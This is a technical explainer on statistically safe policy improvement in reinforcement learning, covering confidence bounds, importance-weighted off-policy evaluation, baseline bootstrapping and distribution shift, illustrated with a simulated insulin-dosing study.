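For each of the 27 candidates, the algorithm takes the days on which the random draw fell inside the candidate's range. Every pair of values was equally likely, so these days are a fair sample of what the candidate would do. The algorithm then computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's safety score and an upper confidence bound on the old policy's. The candidate passes if the first bound is at least as high as the second. The algorithm returns the passing candidate with the highest estimated reward. If none passes, it returns "No Solution Found" and the treatment stays the same.

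Testing 27 candidates on the same days makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. The algorithm therefore divides the permitted 5% chance of error among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the old policy, so each bound must hold with 99.8% confidence. With plenty of data, this makes each margin of error about 77% wider than for a single 95% bound.

This works for a short list of candidates but not for a neural network with countless possible settings. For such cases, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses one fifth of the records to choose a single candidate and the other four fifths only to test it. Because the test records played no part in the choice, there is only one test, and it can use the whole 5%. The 2019 paper splits its data similarly for predicting students' grades, but not for insulin.

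### What happened to the simulated patients

Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment 200 times and compared their algorithm with one that simply returned the candidate with the highest estimated reward. With little data, the comparison algorithm often increased low blood sugar, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. Their own algorithm never increased it, and found a new policy sometimes after one month of data, often after about 75 days, and always after five months.

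By about 75 days the comparison algorithm was also safe at least 95% of the time, so the test caused little delay. But without the test, which is based on the patient's own data, a doctor could not have known that 75 days would be enough for this patient.

At any one amount of data, 200 runs without a harmful change rule out a harmful-change rate above 1.5% with 95% confidence, which is stricter than the required limit of 5%. This result is partly due to an approximate patient model that reduced the noise in the estimates. Without the model, harmful changes did occur, but at a rate still well below the limit.

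The algorithm limits only the harms covered by its safety condition. The original condition did not cover high blood sugar, and the new policies often increased the time the patient spent with it. When Thomas and colleagues instead required that this time not increase, the algorithm returned no solution in any of the 32 runs. This was correct, because every candidate policy either broke the condition or lowered the reward. The researchers also tested four safety conditions on ten simulated adults, and the rate of harmful changes stayed below 5% throughout.

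### Testing a policy on another policy's records

The insulin policy makes one random choice a day, but most random controllers make one at every step. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to bound a new policy's return in that case without running it. Each record from the old policy gets an importance weight,

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T)/π_old(a_T|s_T)],

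which is how much more likely the new policy was to produce the record. The machine's own response probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the method needs no model of the machine.

Suppose the old policy takes action A 20% of the time, the new one always takes it, and A earns a return of 0.9. About 20 records in 100 contain A, and each gets a weight of 5 (1/0.2), while the other 80 get a weight of zero. The average weighted return is 20 × 5 × 0.9/100 = 0.9, which is the new policy's true return.

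The average alone is not enough, because a few records with huge weights can dominate it. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let Xᵢ be the weighted return of record i. The bound caps each Xᵢ at c and then subtracts two margins:

lower bound = average of min(Xᵢ, c) − s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

Here n is the number of records, s is the standard deviation of the capped values, and δ is the permitted chance of error. Capping can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid. A higher cap discards less of the return but makes the last term larger. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.086 for a cap of 10 and 0.86, most of the scale, for a cap of 100. The method uses a small separate part of the data to choose the cap, c.

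The algorithm returns the candidate policy if the lower bound on its performance, computed from the test records, reaches the required level, usually the old policy's performance. Otherwise it returns no solution.

This bound makes no false assumptions about the distribution of the weighted returns, but it is very cautious. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* also tests Student's t-test, which the insulin study uses, and the bootstrap, which resamples the records many times. Both are approximate but need less data. In a task where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, the cautious bound allowed a better policy after 900 records, and the bootstrap did so after as few as 50. Across all the methods, fewer than 0.6% of accepted policies on this task were worse than required, compared with the 5% permitted.

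Each repetition of the procedure adds to the risk of accepting a bad policy. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the 2015 paper's upper bound on the chance of at least one bad acceptance in k rounds from 2δ to kδ. Ten rounds at 5% each could carry a risk of up to 50%. An engineer who wants to limit the overall risk to 5% has to run each of the ten tests at 0.5%.

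### Why the records need randomness

If the new policy is deterministic, a record is usable only if the old policy chose the new policy's action at every step. The table shows how quickly such records become rare over 20 steps.

| Chance that the old policy matches at each step | Usable records | Weight of a usable record | Records needed for 100 usable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 1.2 | 122 |
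| 90% | 12% | 8.2 | 823 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 1,253 | 125,000 |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 | 105 million |

Even if a candidate policy matches the recorded action 90% of the time at each step, fewer than one in a billion 200-step records will match throughout and be usable. The insulin study avoided this problem by making only one choice a day. Each candidate covered a quarter of the old range, so about a quarter of the days were usable, regardless of the number of doses per day.

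A deterministic old policy is the extreme case. If it never takes the new policy's action in some state, records from that state can't show what the action would do, however many there are. Thomas and colleagues note that if a patient always used the same CR and CF, their algorithm couldn't evaluate any other pair. Online advertising has the same problem because the highest bidder always wins the auction. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) points out that this violates the condition that standard off-policy tests rely on. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) addresses the problem by using the randomness in users' clicks instead. An engineer can also fit a model and extrapolate to untried actions, but then the evaluation depends on the model being right.

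When returns cannot be negative, an action missing from the records adds nothing to the average return, so the new policy looks worse than it is and the test is more likely to reject it. If an engineer applies the same weights to damage instead, the missing action adds no damage, so the new policy looks safer than it is.

This gives randomness a use unrelated to the controller's robustness. A MaxEnt policy gives every action some probability, so its records can in principle test any alternative. In practice, a low temperature makes some probabilities too small to help. The worst command in the first table of this report had a probability of 0.004% at α = 0.1, so a single record of it would have a weight of about 25,000. Deliberate, limited randomness, such as the doctor's range of settings, is more useful. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to choose this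 randomness, given that people are subject to the policy while it collects data.

Newer estimators can avoid multiplying ratios over a whole record. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the best achievable error for some of them grows polynomially with the number of steps instead of exponentially. These estimators need more structure in the problem, and *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) shows that the difficulty can return when the old policy's choices depend on its past actions and the records hide part of the state. In one version of its example, two explanations fit the data equally well until an informative record appears. If each record has a one-in-a-million chance of being informative, reducing the chance of picking the wrong explanation to 5% takes about 2.3 million records.

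### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

The methods so far accept or reject a whole policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives an algorithm that decides separately for each action in each state. If the action appears in the data for that state fewer times than a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for it. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data. Here is a made-up state with a threshold of 20.

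| Action | Old policy | Records | Estimated value | Ordinary learner | Baseline bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 30 | 1.2 | 0 | 80% |
| C | 15% | 15 | 0.5 | 0 | 15% |
| D | 5% | 5 | 3.0 | 100% | 5% |

The ordinary learner always chooses D because of five records. Baseline bootstrapping moves probability from A to B, where there is evidence, and leaves the probabilities of C and D unchanged. A variant may also reduce the probability of rarely tried actions, so it would drop C and choose B 95% of the time. This variant loses the formal guarantee, but it was usually safer in the experiments.

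Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for a five-by-five grid and examined the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Ordinary learning improved average performance, but its worst policies were catastrophic, sometimes even with large data sets, because the old policy rarely took some actions and the data contained only one or two examples of them. The worst policies from baseline bootstrapping performed at least as well as the old policy, except for slight losses with a low threshold and only ten recorded runs. In a simulated helicopter task, an ordinary deep learner did much worse than the old policy on average. A neural network version of baseline bootstrapping did better than the old policy, and with a threshold of 8 or more it also did better in the worst 10% of runs. When the old policy was poor and very random, baseline bootstrapping's caution hurt its performance, and ordinary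 learning did best on small data sets.

The guarantee is much weaker than these results. With high probability, the new policy's return falls short of the old one's by at most a certain amount. For the grid, the formula that Laroche and colleagues start from requires about 8 million records of every action in every state to limit that shortfall to 0.1, when the old policy's return is 0.4. Their experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20 records, so the evidence for safety at those settings is empirical.

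*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the data requirement as substantial, and adds a shield that restricts the available actions. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the amount of data needed by using known relations between parts of the problem. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) defers to the old policy when the evidence is too weak. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, its method returned a policy worse than the old one at most 5% of the time.

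Another way to stay close to a safe policy is to limit how many times more likely a new policy can make any action. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from the safe policy to set this limit. They start near the safe policy, loosen the limit step by step, and stop before the estimated risk, plus an allowance for error, exceeds what the user will tolerate. They guarantee a bound on the expected loss, not that 95% of data sets will lead to an acceptable policy. In their tests on designing biological molecules, moderate caution even improved the results, because the program wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work. If the safe policy were deterministic, the limit would allow no change, because multiplying the zero probability of every other action would leave it at zero.

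### The price of direct testing

Engineers can avoid importance weights by running the new controller itself, but they need many runs to rule out rare failures. As in the earlier example of 300 crash-free runs, n independent runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 such runs.

A single failure makes the test considerably longer. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution of the safety probability after n runs with k failures, from which these numbers follow:

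| Failures seen | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 |

The engineers have to choose the number of runs beforehand, because stopping as soon as the result looks good raises the chance of error. If they repair the controller after a failure, it is a new controller, so the count restarts from zero.

For one patient, 30,000 days is 82 years. A trial with 1,000 patients would need only 30 days, but days from the same patient resemble each other, so they would provide less evidence than 30,000 independent days. The insulin study could work with a few months of data because it tested only whether low blood sugar would increase on average, which is easier than showing that a dangerous episode is rarer than one in 10,000.

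Certifying an average can also take many episodes if a single run can do a lot of damage. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) finds that 100 test episodes are too few to certify an average cost, however low the observed costs are. The reason is the last term in the bound above. If an episode's cost can range from 0 to 1,000, that term is 87 after 100 episodes, even if every observed cost was zero, and falls to 4.3 after 2,000.

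### A narrow policy without the evidence

The ordinary learner in the table of four actions always takes D, so its entropy is zero, but its only evidence for D is five records. Training narrows a policy because one estimate is higher than the others, whether it comes from five records or 5,000. If the estimate is wrong, the controller repeats the mistake every time, as in the earlier offline example. The baseline bootstrapping policy in the same table has a higher entropy, 0.61, but there is more reason to trust it.

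The insulin policies that passed the test were also random, drawing CR and CF every day from a range a quarter of the original size. They had less entropy than the old policy, but the confidence in them came from the days when CR and CF fell inside that range. Their remaining randomness would also let a doctor test a further reduction, which would not be possible if the range were narrowed to a single pair at once.

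Narrowing a policy also doesn't change the number of clean runs in the last table, because that number depends only on the failure rate to be ruled out.

### When the patient or the plant changes

All these tests use past data to predict future behaviour, so they must assume that the process that generates states and rewards stays the same. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* states this assumption and says that its guarantees are only approximate when it fails. A 95% bound does not account for a patient who starts to exercise more, and the insulin study did not simulate physical activity.

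*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) forecasts future performance from past trends. The method requires every policy's performance to change smoothly, from causes the controller does not influence. A slow seasonal drift could meet these conditions, but a sudden illness, a broken valve, or wear caused by the controller would not.

A change of patient can be just as serious. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight safety-constrained algorithms on simulated patients with diabetes. Policies that met the safety limits in training often broke them on new patients. A statistical test on the training patients would have missed this too. Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem by using each patient's own data, so their certificate applies only to that patient.

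Kwon and colleagues added a shield that forecasts blood sugar for several possible doses and makes the risky ones less likely. For two of the stronger algorithms, the shield increased the time spent in the healthy range by 13 to 14%. Like the penalties discussed earlier, it still leaves some probability of a risky dose. It also turns off its forecasts for readings between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where small errors made it overreact. That range includes 70 mg/dL, the clinical limit for low blood sugar. The shield is useful as a second safeguard, but it has no statistical guarantee for new patients.

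*GUIDE* (2026) notes that most research on learned insulin control uses the same family of simulators as these two studies, and that these simulators do not capture the full variability of real patients. Hospital records are more realistic but harder to use. *Insulin4RL* (2026), which presents a data set from intensive care, reports that trials on new patients are scarce, so off-policy tests have become the standard way to judge safety. It also shows that the same records can lead to different policies under different assumptions about timing. Doctors do not record the probability with which they chose each dose, so analysts must estimate it, and any error in that estimate carries over into every importance weight.

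Recent methods make better use of limited data, but they still need relevant data. *PERRY* (2025) builds confidence intervals from both real and synthetic records. *Hi-CoLA* (2026), designed for buses with flexible routes, learns a lower bound on performance from operating data and trains the policy to maximise that bound. The result is a decision on whether to deploy, based on a comparison with an existing baseline.

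A new controller can make the old data irrelevant. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes how a controller changes the flow of electricity in a power grid, so the grid reaches conditions that were rare in the historical data, and a safety threshold calibrated on that data can fail. The paper proposes calibrating on a fresh sample from the new conditions and checking doubtful cases with a full calculation. A grid operator can run such calculations before anything overloads, but there is no equally reliable calculation for a patient, and collecting a fresh sample would require the patient to take the new doses for days.
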